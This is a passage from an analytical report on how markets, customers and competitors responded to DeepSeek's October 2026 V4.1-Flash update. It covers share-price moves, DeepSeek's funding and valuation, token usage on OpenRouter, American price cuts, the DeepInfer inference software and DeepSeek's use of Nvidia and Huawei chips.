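Memory was still in short supply in October. On 12 October Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, warned that a lack of capital could become a bigger obstacle to building AI than shortages of chips, memory or electricity, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026). On 20 October Huxiu cited industry estimates that high-bandwidth memory had become so expensive that Chinese AI chips had less of it and still cost more. This evidence counts against the idea that efficient models were about to leave memory makers short of customers. It doesn't rule out an effect on demand from V4.1-Flash,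 since the shortage might have been worse without it.

Micron, the largest American memory maker, fell 5.6% on 16 October, the day before DeepSeek's update. 中财网's *美股成交额前20：存储芯片股重挫 美光跌超5%居首* (2026) attributes the fall to growing fears of too much memory capacity in 2029. Memory makers plan factories years in advance, and a design that only shortens the queue for memory in 2026 could leave some of those factories idle in 2029. This is a more serious version of September's worry, but it depends on how much people are using AI by then.

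In September, the Korean companies' shares traded at about four times the profits analysts forecast for the coming year, compared with 19 times for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. A price that low implies that many investors already expected profits to drop sharply after the shortage. Isaac Thong, who manages an Asian fund at Aberdeen, told Bloomberg that the shares "look cheap". Both companies' shares fell again on Friday 20 November. *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (Choi, 2026) attributed the fall to a sell-off on Wall Street and fears of an AI bubble.

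### The week before the October update

By the time DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on Saturday 17 October, investors had been selling AI shares for more than a week. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had fallen for eight trading days in a row, its longest run of losses since October 2008, and was down about 15.7%. The Nasdaq had lost 4.5% that week.

Most of the worry was about debt. The data-centre company CoreWeave owed more than $51 billion, and its shares fell 11.9% on the Friday alone, according to *纳指重挫2.14%！美股AI板块血流成河，英伟达跌1.43%，油价大幅飙高* (陈, 2026). Insuring its debt against default for five years cost 11.17% of the insured amount per year, which 中财网 translates into a 63% chance of default within that time. The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026) also cites expensive oil and possible interest rate rises, both of which make it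 harder for indebted companies to finance data centres.

Cheap Chinese models hardly featured in these explanations. Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, gave four reasons for investors to be cautious over the following month: rising bond yields, oil prices driven up by war, the growing chance of a Democratic sweep in the midterm elections, and the recent behaviour of AI shares.

### The first trading days after the update

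When New York's exchanges opened on Monday 19 October, the new model was already available and a report had appeared that DeepSeek planned to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The table shows how shares moved before and after the weekend. Friday's figures come from 陈 and from 财联社's *美股收盘：科技重挫纳指跌超2% 红利、能源巨头再创新高* (2026). Monday's come from 财联社's *美股收盘：AI概念回暖纳指涨超1% 存储、芯片板块明显反弹* (2026), and Tuesday's from 陈's *分化！道指涨超500点，纳指下挫，龙头科技股走低，SpaceX盘后飙高5%，中概股普涨，油价回落* (2026).

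| Share or index | Friday 16 October | Monday 19 October | Tuesday 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.1% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| S&P 500 | −1.1% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| Nvidia | −1.4% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| Micron | −5.6% | +3.0% | −1.0% |
| SK Hynix (US-listed shares) | −6.6% | +4.7% | −2.2% |
| CoreWeave | −11.9% | −0.4% | +1.7% |
| Nasdaq Golden Dragon (Chinese companies listed in the US) | −1.3% | −0.3% | +0.7% |

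Almost everything that a cheap, efficient model might have hurt went up on Monday. With the beta of 2 and alpha of zero used for the earlier releases, Nvidia's abnormal return that day was:

**1.38% − (2 × 0.41%) = about +0.6%**

Tuesday's was about −0.9%, bringing the two-day total to −0.3%. For a share as volatile as Nvidia's, that is too small to distinguish from zero, and it is tiny compared with the −14% of the R1 crash.

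Memory shares rose more than the chip index, which gained 1.6% on Monday. The opposite happened in September, although the October model has the same small cache.

Reports of Monday's trading attributed the rise to investors buying back shares that had fallen a long way and to several favourable analyst notes. Goldman Sachs upgraded CoreWeave, J.P. Morgan upgraded Intel, and Morgan Stanley made Amazon its "top pick", which lifted Amazon's shares by 5%. Michael James, a trader at Rosenblatt Securities, told Reuters that nothing had changed since Friday's close "other than nothing bad happened over the weekend". Reuters' report, which The Straits Times carried as *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026), does not mention DeepSeek, and neither do Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares rebound* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Bounces Back as AI Trade Freshens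 Up*.

Chinese technology shares showed no clearer sign of a reaction. In New York on the Friday, Baidu fell 2.9%, Alibaba 1.8% and Tencent 1.6%, but most other technology companies also fell. On Tuesday Baidu gained 0.9%, Tencent 0.4% and Alibaba almost nothing. Among well-known Chinese shares, the electric-car makers Xpeng and Li Auto gained the most that day.

Shares in CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary computer memory, fell sharply at the open on Monday, and the company's market value slipped below 3 trillion yuan, according to a headline listed with 每日经济新闻's *美股三大指数收盘涨跌不一，纳指收涨超1%，存储、半导体板块齐涨* (2026). DeepSeek's model could have contributed, but so could Friday's tumble in New York's memory shares. That happened after Chinese exchanges had closed, so Monday was the first chance for CXMT's investors to respond to it. American memory shares rose a few hours later.

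The update made so little difference because it changed neither the price per token nor the design, and investors had known about both for five weeks. There was also new evidence that AI chips were still in demand. Huxiu cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the cost of renting Nvidia's B200 chips had risen by nearly 15% in about a week. A strong market could still have hidden a small negative effect, as it could have in April.

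### The fall on 22 October

Baker had warned that the week could bring an even bigger shock, and stocks fell sharply on Thursday. The S&P 500 lost 1.2%, its worst day since July, and the Nasdaq lost 2.6%, according to AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index dropped 6.7%. Nvidia fell 4.4%, Micron 6.2% and SK Hynix's US-listed shares 8.1%.

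财联社's *美股收盘：芯片、存储、光概念大幅回落 纳指重挫2.6％* (2026) traces the Nasdaq's 2.6% fall to two pieces of news. Meta had disclosed after Wednesday's close that it had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mostly on AI computing and infrastructure. Then Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in an interview that a shortage of capital was holding back companies that rent out AI chips. Traders at Wells Fargo wrote that his remark had caused panic and revived worries about credit. Oil prices also jumped after reports that the United States and Israel had drawn up plans for new strikes on Iran.

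The losses fit worries about credit better than worries about cheap models. CoreWeave lost 10.1% and Meta 7.0%, while Alphabet and Microsoft, which also sell AI but have stronger finances, lost 3.1% and 2.2%. Apple, which has mostly stayed out of the race to build data centres, rose 1.2% to a record. Cheap models could still matter indirectly, because lenders worry more about a data centre if its customers can get AI for less elsewhere. But Thursday's news didn't make that any more likely than it had been on Monday.

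The week's losses were also smaller than Thursday's headlines might suggest. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,663, four points above its last close before DeepSeek released the update. The Nasdaq closed 0.5% below its pre-release level.

### Investors put money into DeepSeek

Public markets did not react to the October model, but private investors were competing for a share of the company. Bloomberg reported on 6 October that DeepSeek would raise at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) notes that CNBC's sources put the possible total as high as $15 billion and that Chinese outlets reported about 100 billion yuan. These reports came 11 days before the update, so the investors cannot have been responding to it, though they did have nearly four weeks' experience of V4.1-Flash.

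The round closed in November with 31 investors. Besides Tencent, China Mobile and CATL, Huxiu lists China Telecom, the phone maker vivo, the social media company Xiaohongshu and the memory-chip designer GigaDevice, as well as several venture capital firms. Some of these companies have reasons to invest besides financial returns. For example, DeepSeek tuned the October update to work with Tencent's coding tool, CodeBuddy.

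The new investors got little say in how DeepSeek operates. They invested through a partnership that holds the shares for them. The partnership's manager is a company 99% owned by Liang, DeepSeek's founder, so he can normally decide how the partnership votes. DeepSeek used the same arrangement for its first outside funding round. Chinese regulators pay close attention to who controls a company that wants to list, so many people took this structure as a sign that DeepSeek was preparing to go public.

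### A valuation of 75 times revenue

Huxiu put DeepSeek's valuation in October at about 75 times its annualised revenue of 6.7 billion yuan:

**6.7 billion yuan × 75 ≈ 500 billion yuan, or a little over $70 billion**

That was up from about $52 billion in May.

For a valuation of 500 billion yuan to equal ten times revenue, still a high multiple for most companies, DeepSeek's revenue would have to grow to 50 billion yuan, about 7.5 times its October level. If DeepSeek halved its prices in the meantime, customers would have to buy 15 times as many tokens. That will be difficult for a company that gives away its parameters and competes on price. DeepSeek did add a source of income in October, when it began charging 5 yuan per thousand web searches.

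Huxiu concludes that the valuation depends almost entirely on hopes for DeepSeek's next big model, especially on whether the company can train it on Huawei's chips. If it can't, or if governments restrict the company further, the valuation could fall.

In September, when V4.1-Flash came out, reports said DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. 三立新聞網 relayed an estimate that the company could be worth 2.5 trillion yuan once it listed. That would be about 370 times its annualised revenue and five times its October valuation, and little in DeepSeek's finances supports it.

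Chinese media named CITIC again on 19 November and reported that DeepSeek planned to start the listing process before the end of the year. Huxiu, in its article on the funding round, asked why a company that had just raised so much money was in such a hurry to list. Its plan for a large data centre may be part of the reason. DeepSeek's investors will also want a way to sell their shares eventually, and valuations were high in 2026.

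### What cheap models mean for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic could still have been vulnerable to cheap models even though chip shares stayed calm, because price competition can hurt a developer while its suppliers do well. Suppose a developer sells $100 million of AI that costs $60 million to run, leaving $40 million for research and staff. If competition forces its prices down by 20% and customers use the same amount, it takes in $80 million and has $20 million left. To get back to $40 million, it has to sell twice as much AI, which takes twice as much computing.

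Baker doubted that cheap AI could pay for American developers' commitments. The investor David Friedberg had made a more general version of this argument long before, on the podcast *All-In* soon after R1. He said that if models keep getting better and cheaper, much of their value may go to the people and businesses that use them, with little left for the developers. Steven Sinofsky of the venture capital firm a16z compared AI in 2025 with the early internet, when companies such as Cisco and AOL led the technology but did not keep control of the industry's profits.

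Huxiu was more worried about the Chinese developers. In September and October, American companies released a series of cheap models distilled from their larger ones. Huxiu judged that Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 was the first small American model to offer better value than most comparable Chinese ones. It also relayed a view in the industry that American developers had slowed their Chinese rivals by hiding their models' reasoning, which makes distillation harder. On that view, the Chinese developers had been about three months behind after Kimi K3 and were now six to twelve months behind. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic could charge a premium for their best models and compete on price with their smaller ones.

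That advantage may not last. Huxiu saw V4.1-Flash-1017 as the start of a Chinese response, with updates to Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen due within a month or two. Even if American developers win the competition to sell cheap AI, they will have done so by cutting their own prices.

The first big drop in expectations for Anthropic that autumn came before DeepSeek's update. In mid-October some investors cut the value they expected Anthropic to have at its stock market listing from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Huxiu. On 16 October the Straits Times described this rethinking as part of the worry about how companies would finance AI. SoftBank, whose shares investors usually treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, had by then lost about half its value since June, also mainly because of concern about its finances.

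Ron Albahary, chief investment officer of the wealth manager LNW, thought investors had assumed that every AI investment would pay off. He told Xinhua they would now be "much more discriminating" about which companies could earn enough to justify their debts. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley considered the fall in prices healthy because it had made some investors less complacent. Cheap models are one reason to doubt that a particular developer will earn enough, but neither Albahary nor Shalett singled out DeepSeek.

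Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 19 November, which valued the company at a little over $1.2 trillion. They closed up 17% at $97.17 that day and fell 8.5% to $88.91 the next. Huxiu called this a weak debut, although buyers at the offer price were still 7% ahead. The S&P 500 fell 2.0% on the second day, so part of Anthropic's fall came from the wider market, but one earlier day of trading was too little to estimate reliably how much.

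## How American AI companies and their customers responded

Many American companies were already trying to spend less on AI when DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October. OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut prices by then, in at least some cases to match each other.

### Customers under pressure to cut costs

The consulting firm Accenture told many employees that from 1 October it would pay centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person per month. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that some of them had been using $500 to $1,000 a month, including one who was building an AI tool for several clients. Employees can use more if they find a project or team to pay for it, and those on a premium plan get $250 of use a week. Earlier in the year, according to Wright, Accenture had reportedly told senior staff that they would not be promoted to leadership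 unless they used AI.

Accenture told Cox that its approach was to "provide the right tool for the right work". Cox's story doesn't mention DeepSeek, and the employees in it wanted to keep Claude. But project managers who must pay for AI from their own budgets have a new reason to compare prices.

Some companies had already moved to Chinese models. The AI start-up Lindy switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 中新经纬. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was turning to Chinese models to cut costs. Airbnb adopted Alibaba's Qwen and praised it as fast and cheap. 中新经纬 gives no savings figures for Coinbase or Airbnb, but cites a CNBC report in which experts said open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

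These companies all made their decisions before October, so the decisions show which way customers were moving but not what effect the new model had. Crivello's figure is a forecast, and it is hard to judge without knowing Lindy's total bill.

### Usage on OpenRouter

The best public data on October usage come from the marketplace OpenRouter. In the week to 25 October, V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 33.6 trillion tokens there, more than any other model, and the September version came second. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports a total of 188 trillion tokens for all models, up almost 15% from the previous week.

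DeepSeek was growing quickly before the update. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that V4.1-Flash processed 41 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens, or 24%, in the week of 5 to 11 October, and that its use had risen 60% in a week. In the week to 22 November, the two versions together processed 80.4 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 38%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. That increase of 39 trillion tokens was slightly more than the growth of the whole marketplace over the same six weeks, so combined use of all other models fell slightly. The totals don't show whether existing customers switched to DeepSeek or new customers chose it.

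American companies do much better when measured in money. The brokerage CLSA compared shares of OpenRouter's tokens and spending in January and September, and 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026) reports the results:

| Developers | Tokens, January | Tokens, September | Spending, January | Spending, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 65% | 31% | 94% | 70% |
| Chinese | 22% | 65% | 6% | 30% |

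Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives the relative price of its tokens in September:

**(30 ÷ 65) ÷ (70 ÷ 31) = about 0.20**

Customers paid about a fifth as much per token for Chinese models as for American ones, on average. Anthropic received 28% of spending and OpenAI 27%. DeepSeek received 7.1% in the last full week of September, behind Zhipu's 10.5%.

CLSA calls the trend an example of the Jevons paradox, because weekly spending on Chinese models had risen 27-fold since the start of the year even though their average price fell steeply. Lower prices probably account for only part of that growth, because the models also improved, agents became more common and OpenRouter attracted more customers.

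OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market. Its figures leave out work that customers send directly to a developer or a cloud company, work they run on their own computers, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. They would not normally include Accenture's Claude Enterprise accounts, for example. DeepSeek says one of its own clusters serves 155 trillion tokens a day. That would be about 1,085 trillion a week, nearly six times the weekly total for all models on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's figures are useful for following changes among developers who can easily switch models, but they don't measure market share.

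### DeepInfer

On 20 October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the inference software behind its own service. Inference software takes in users' requests, divides the work among the chips and sends back the answers. Better software lets the same chips serve more people, and DeepSeek said it hoped to "help the community lower compute costs" by sharing DeepInfer.

DeepInfer gets much of its efficiency from skipping unnecessary computation. V4.1-Flash can process most of a prompt with only half of its layers, and DeepInfer runs just the last 128 tokens through the other half. DeepSeek says this nearly halves the computation needed to process prompts (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*).

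DeepInfer also speeds up text generation. The model's drafting network proposes tokens in groups of five. A component estimates which ones the main model will accept, and the main model checks only the most likely ones. This cuts the number of drafted tokens it checks by about 30%, which DeepSeek estimates lets its chips produce 4% to 7% more text.

DeepSeek released a second tool, deepseek-recipe, that converts requests between the formats of the main AI services and the tokens a model reads. With this tool, anyone who hosts DeepSeek's model can offer the same programming interface as DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). A customer could then move from DeepSeek's service to an American host without rewriting much software.

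DeepInfer makes self-hosting easier mainly for companies with a lot of hardware. The smallest set-up that DeepSeek describes as efficient has 128 chips, half for reading prompts and half for writing answers. The software runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950, but not on Nvidia's older H200s. Companies with H200s can instead use the free program vLLM, which can run V4.1-Flash on four of them. DeepInfer supports only V4.1-Flash so far, although DeepSeek plans to add future models.

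DeepSeek also held back its code for managing the cache and spreading work evenly across chips, saying both were closely tied to its internal systems, though it described how they work in a blog post. Other hosts will have to build these parts themselves to match DeepSeek's costs, especially for coding agents, which get most of their input from the cache.

The documents published with DeepInfer also give some evidence on whether DeepSeek sells below cost. They give revenue as $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices. DeepSeek's V3 report assumed in 2024 that an older Nvidia chip rented for $2 an hour. Newer chips cost more, but probably not 19 times as much. The $38 figure presumably depends on the chips being busy and the customers paying, and the revenue also has to cover research and staff. Even so, it suggests DeepSeek's prices are low mainly because its model needs little computing.

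Other hosts may be even cheaper. Wright cites an OpenRouter price of $0.12 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash, a fifth of DeepSeek's off-peak rate.

### Price cuts and free credits from American companies

American developers made a series of offers in the weeks before DeepSeek's update. 钛媒体's *硅谷AI杀疯了，DeepSeek们的性价比还剩多少？*, published on 16 October, calls this a subsidy war. The table lists the main offers, with some details from 字母榜's *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026).

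| Date | Company | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at about half the price of the GPT-5.6 versions |
| 7 October | Anthropic | Released Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and halved the price of cached input for Sonnet 5.5 |
| Early October | Anthropic | Gave subscribers to its Max plans $100 or $200 of developer credit a month, and Team customers up to $500 |
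| 12 October | OpenAI | Raised the default amount of text its coding agent, Codex, can handle at once from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens |
| By 16 October | OpenAI | Gave subscribers "reset cards", which restore a used-up allowance early |
| By 16 October | Anthropic | Offered start-ups a free year of its Team plan and $1,000 of credit |
| Until 31 December | Google | Charges half price for Gemini 3.8 Flash |

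Anthropic's price cut for Haiku saves customers less than the nominal 90% on input. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the new model splits the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as the old one, which reduces the saving to about 87.5%. For prompts over 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges five times as much per token, so the saving is about 37.5%.

Haiku's list prices of $0.10 for new input and $0.50 for output are still lower than DeepSeek's off-peak prices. But Haiku's cached input costs $0.01 per million tokens, more than three times what DeepSeek charges. The hypothetical coding task that costs $0.16 on DeepSeek's model off-peak and $0.33 at peak times would cost this much on Haiku 5.5:

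**(9.5 × $0.01) + (0.5 × $0.10) + (0.1 × $0.50) = about $0.20**

This assumes the same number of tokens and no prompt over 100,000 tokens. If every prompt were longer than that, which is common in big coding projects, the bill would be nearly $1. Haiku therefore competes closely for short prompts but costs much more for long ones.

### Whether DeepSeek caused the cuts

None of these offers can be a response to V4.1-Flash-1017, because they all came first. Some could be responses to the September version.

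Competition with OpenAI is the easiest explanation for Anthropic's price cuts. Haiku 5.5 came out 15 days after OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and costs the same for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Sonnet's new price for cached input also matches that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. 字母榜 suggests another motive, that Anthropic was about to go public and wanted to grow first.

OpenAI's price cuts are more likely to be related to DeepSeek. Luna appeared 12 days after V4.1-Flash, at prices just below DeepSeek's off-peak rates. However, OpenAI had already cut the price of Luna's predecessor by 80% in July. Kimi K3 came out that month, so Chinese competition may have influenced the earlier cut too. A wish to win customers from Anthropic and Google would explain both cuts equally well.

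Google does not seem to have tried to match DeepSeek's prices. Even at half price, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 for new input and $3.75 for output, five to six times DeepSeek's off-peak rates. Google will double its prices for the model on 1 January 2027.

DeepSeek may still have influenced all three companies indirectly. TMTPost (钛媒体) describes the American offers as a price war that DeepSeek popularized and that has spread to Silicon Valley. Because Chinese models have been cheap for years, customers now expect lower prices, whichever company makes the next cut.

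### The Chinese argument that DeepSeek's advantage was shrinking

钛媒体 argues that generous American subscriptions have made Chinese models less of a bargain than their token prices suggest. It relies mainly on a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which measured how many tokens a subscriber can use on each plan and what those tokens would cost at the developer's normal rates. About 96.6% of the tokens in the test were cached input.

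| Plan | Monthly fee | Value of use at normal rates, as a multiple of the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Max 20x, using Sonnet 5.5 | $200 | 62.6 |
| Claude Max 20x, using Opus 5.5 | $200 | 58.6 |
| MiniMax Token Ultra | $132 | 23.4 |
| Zhipu GLM Coding Max | $168 | 11.6 |
| Kimi Code Ultra | $199 | 6.7 |

A discount that large could close almost all of the price gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic. The example coding task costs $9.75 on Claude Opus 5 at normal rates. If a subscriber's monthly use of that model were worth 58.6 times the subscription fee at those rates, the task would effectively cost about $0.17, almost the same as on DeepSeek's model off-peak.

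But only subscribers who use their entire allowance every month get the full discount. A subscriber who uses a tenth of it pays ten times as much per task. Companies that pay by usage, as Accenture does, don't get this discount. The multiples also depend on each developer's normal rates, so a developer with high rates looks more generous.

The test covered MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot but not DeepSeek. The user complaints that 钛媒体 collected are about the same kind of subscription. One developer used 30% of a monthly Moonshot allowance on a coding task that took about six hours. 钛媒体 accepts that Chinese models can still be cheaper for occasional use, for bulk processing and for companies that want to run a model themselves or build it into their own software. The argument is therefore stronger against Moonshot and Zhipu than against DeepSeek, whose prices per token are much lower than Moonshot's.

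### Was the industry alarmed?

Public comment from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on the October model is hard to find. Journalists and the economist Dean Baker made most of the dramatic statements. Wright ended an article on DeepInfer with "Your move, OpenAI and Anthropic," and The Information described "significant improvements" over the previous version.

People in the industry, many of them customers who liked the savings, had said much more about cheap Chinese models over the summer. The founder of LilyList, which helps people manage their digital legacies, told reporters that more than 90% of people don't need Anthropic's models. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that more companies wanted affordable AI that they could control themselves, which often meant a Chinese model. Neither was alarmed by this, but start-ups like these feared that Washington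 might ban the models.

In July, Anthropic publicly complained about how Moonshot had trained Kimi K3. The complaint shows that Anthropic took Chinese competition seriously, but it is weak evidence that the company feared a small update to V4.1-Flash.

### Why companies stay with American models

American models' share of spending on OpenRouter shows that many customers still pay more for them when they could easily switch to a cheaper model. Yicai Global attributes this partly to quality, writing that Chinese models still lag "in the ability to reliably complete more difficult tasks". The October model is well behind Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which supports this claim.

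A better success rate can be worth a higher price. Suppose one model costs $0.16 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $9.75 and succeeds 80% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the expensive model costs $959 more and fails 20 fewer times, so avoiding each failure costs about $48. The expensive model is probably the better buy if a failure takes a programmer an hour to fix, but not if it takes five minutes.

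Customers don't always choose this carefully, though. On OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 took the largest share of spending on classification, which includes simple jobs such as sorting customer messages by subject. Its high price inflates that share, but some of the model's users could probably save money with a small model.

Security and data rules also affect whether companies use DeepSeek. Using its own service means sending prompts to a company in China, which is reason enough for many banks, hospitals and law firms to avoid it. Companies can keep their prompts from DeepSeek by running the model on their own chips or renting it from an American host, but worries remain about how the model behaves and whether it writes secure code. The October ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies doesn't apply to private companies, but it may make cautious ones hesitate.

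American developers can also make their models easier to buy. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the model as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, where many large companies already have contracts and security approvals. Chinese developers are starting to use the same channels. CLSA is watching sales of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 through Amazon as a test of whether open-weight models can win large customers abroad.

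Companies also want a supplier that gives them plenty of warning before changing a product. In September, DeepSeek gave four days' notice before replacing V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026), so companies that had spent months testing V4-Pro had little time to test its replacement. Companies running their own copies of V4-Pro could keep using it for as long as they liked.

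## Which chips DeepSeek uses, and its plan to train on Huawei's

In its accounts of how it pretrained V4 and V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek does not name the chips it used. Claims that it built them on less powerful chips therefore rest on indirect evidence, most of which suggests it used Nvidia chips. There is much better evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can run the finished models.

For inference, a fairly small group of chips can answer requests on its own, and a company with more customers can add more groups. Pretraining requires thousands of chips to work together on one model for weeks, so chips that are good enough for inference may still be unsuitable for pretraining.

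### What DeepSeek has disclosed

| Model | Chips used for pretraining | Chips that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V4 | Not stated | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V4.1-Flash | Not stated | Nvidia and Ascend |

In its technical report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek says it trained the model on 45 trillion tokens but refers to the hardware only as "GPUs". DeepSeek calls Huawei's chips "NPUs", so "GPUs" suggests Nvidia chips, though engineers sometimes use the term loosely for any AI chip.

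The V4 report, *DeepSeek-V4*, contains a stronger clue that DeepSeek had a training system built for Nvidia's chips, although the company could have had another for Ascend. The report describes how DeepSeek made the backward pass reproducible. This step works out how to adjust each parameter, and it happens only in training. The description uses Nvidia's name for the processing units inside a chip, and DeepSeek checked some of its code against versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

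Gordon reported in April that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. In the technical report, DeepSeek says more narrowly that it tested a way of scheduling data exchanges on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and reports speed-ups for inference and for generating practice answers in reinforcement learning. 财联社's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) also says DeepSeek had mainly used Ascend for inference until then.

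The October update probably involved no new pretraining, since it kept the September model's design and DeepSeek credits the gains to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek may have used Ascend chips for some of the reinforcement learning, but it has not said so.

### What Huawei's support means in practice

Huawei announced "full support" for V4, meaning that customers could run the finished model on Ascend chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting parts of the model's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. According to a book cited by 财联社, Huawei and DeepSeek had got two earlier models, V3 and R1, running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips within days of Nvidia's crash in January 2025.

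Training has been harder. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times story from August 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its planned successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Industry sources said Chinese chips still lagged in stability, connections and software.

In June 2026 a Huawei-led team reported that it had post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which DeepSeek had already pretrained. Feng (2026), covering the same project in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

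### Allegations about restricted Nvidia chips

Some American officials say DeepSeek's chips were more powerful than export controls allow. Before V4 came out, Reuters reported that an unnamed senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained the model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Reuters could not find out what the official based this on. Gordon also mentions older claims that DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia chips or got access to them through front companies in countries such as Malaysia. If the official was right about V4, the claim that DeepSeek built it on weak chips is wrong.

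DeepSeek would not have needed a huge secret stock, though. TMTPost's *deepseek为什么要在此时拥抱华为？* (2026) reports that Liang told investors in July that the company ran about 20,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H series, which includes the H800. V3's pretraining took 2,664,000 hours on H800s, and V4-Pro's took about three times as much computing. At the same efficiency, V4-Pro would have needed:

**2,664,000 × 3 ≈ 8 million chip-hours**

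A quarter of DeepSeek's chips could supply that in about 67 days if they were as fast as H800s. V4.1-Flash would have taken less than half as long. A total in "equivalents" could include older chips, newer ones and chips DeepSeek should not have had, so these figures don't show which chips it used.

### The software for Ascend chips

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published a set of programming tools for Ascend chips. Each corresponds to a tool DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips.

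The set includes a compiler for TileLang, a language for describing calculations fairly simply. The compiler translates these descriptions into instructions for a particular chip. The set also includes libraries of fast, ready-made calculations. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, which is most of a model's arithmetic, and FlashMLA handles attention, the step that relates each token to earlier text. A communication library, DeepEP, moves tokens between the chips that hold a model's different experts.

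Engineers who adapt a finished model to a new chip have to support only one fixed design and can ignore the backward pass. Researchers developing a model keep changing the design, and each change may need new code for both inference and training. With these tools, they can do more of that work directly on Ascend. TMTPost says DeepSeek had already written most of V4's training operations in TileLang, so it should be able to move them to Ascend with little rewriting.

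DeepSeek has also made some technical choices with other chips in mind. For its models' search component, it chose a four-bit number format that many kinds of chips support, even though other formats were more accurate in its tests.

Good software does not guarantee that a long training run will work. Huawei's developer community has published a guide to pretraining very large models on the company's newest systems, but according to Huxiu, the engineers trained only a model the size of V4-Flash and analysed the larger ones on paper. They did not disclose how many chips they used or how efficiently the chips worked.

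### The plan to pretrain on the Ascend 950DT

In early September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The company meant to use them for inference and had no plans to train on them.

The Information reported something different in mid-October. According to Huxiu's account of the story, DeepSeek plans to start pretraining its next leading model on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026 and is working with Huawei on the design of future chips. Huxiu adds that DeepSeek calls this its biggest gamble. The company may have changed its mind since September, or Bloomberg's sources may not have known the whole plan. Both stories rely on unnamed sources.

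DeepSeek has a strong reason to try training on Huawei's chips. Liang told investors that chips were so scarce and expensive that spending even 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) on them in 2026 would be an achievement. He estimated that training a top model might take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. By that estimate, even the whole Inner Mongolia order would be too small, although DeepSeek's next model may not need that much computing.

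The table compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B200. The figures come from Huxiu, except for the B200's memory, which is the maximum Nvidia gave when it announced the chip.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, with 8-bit numbers | 1 quadrillion | about 4.5 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | up to 192 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 4 TB per second | about 8 TB per second |
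| Speed of links to other chips | 2 TB per second | 1.8 TB per second |

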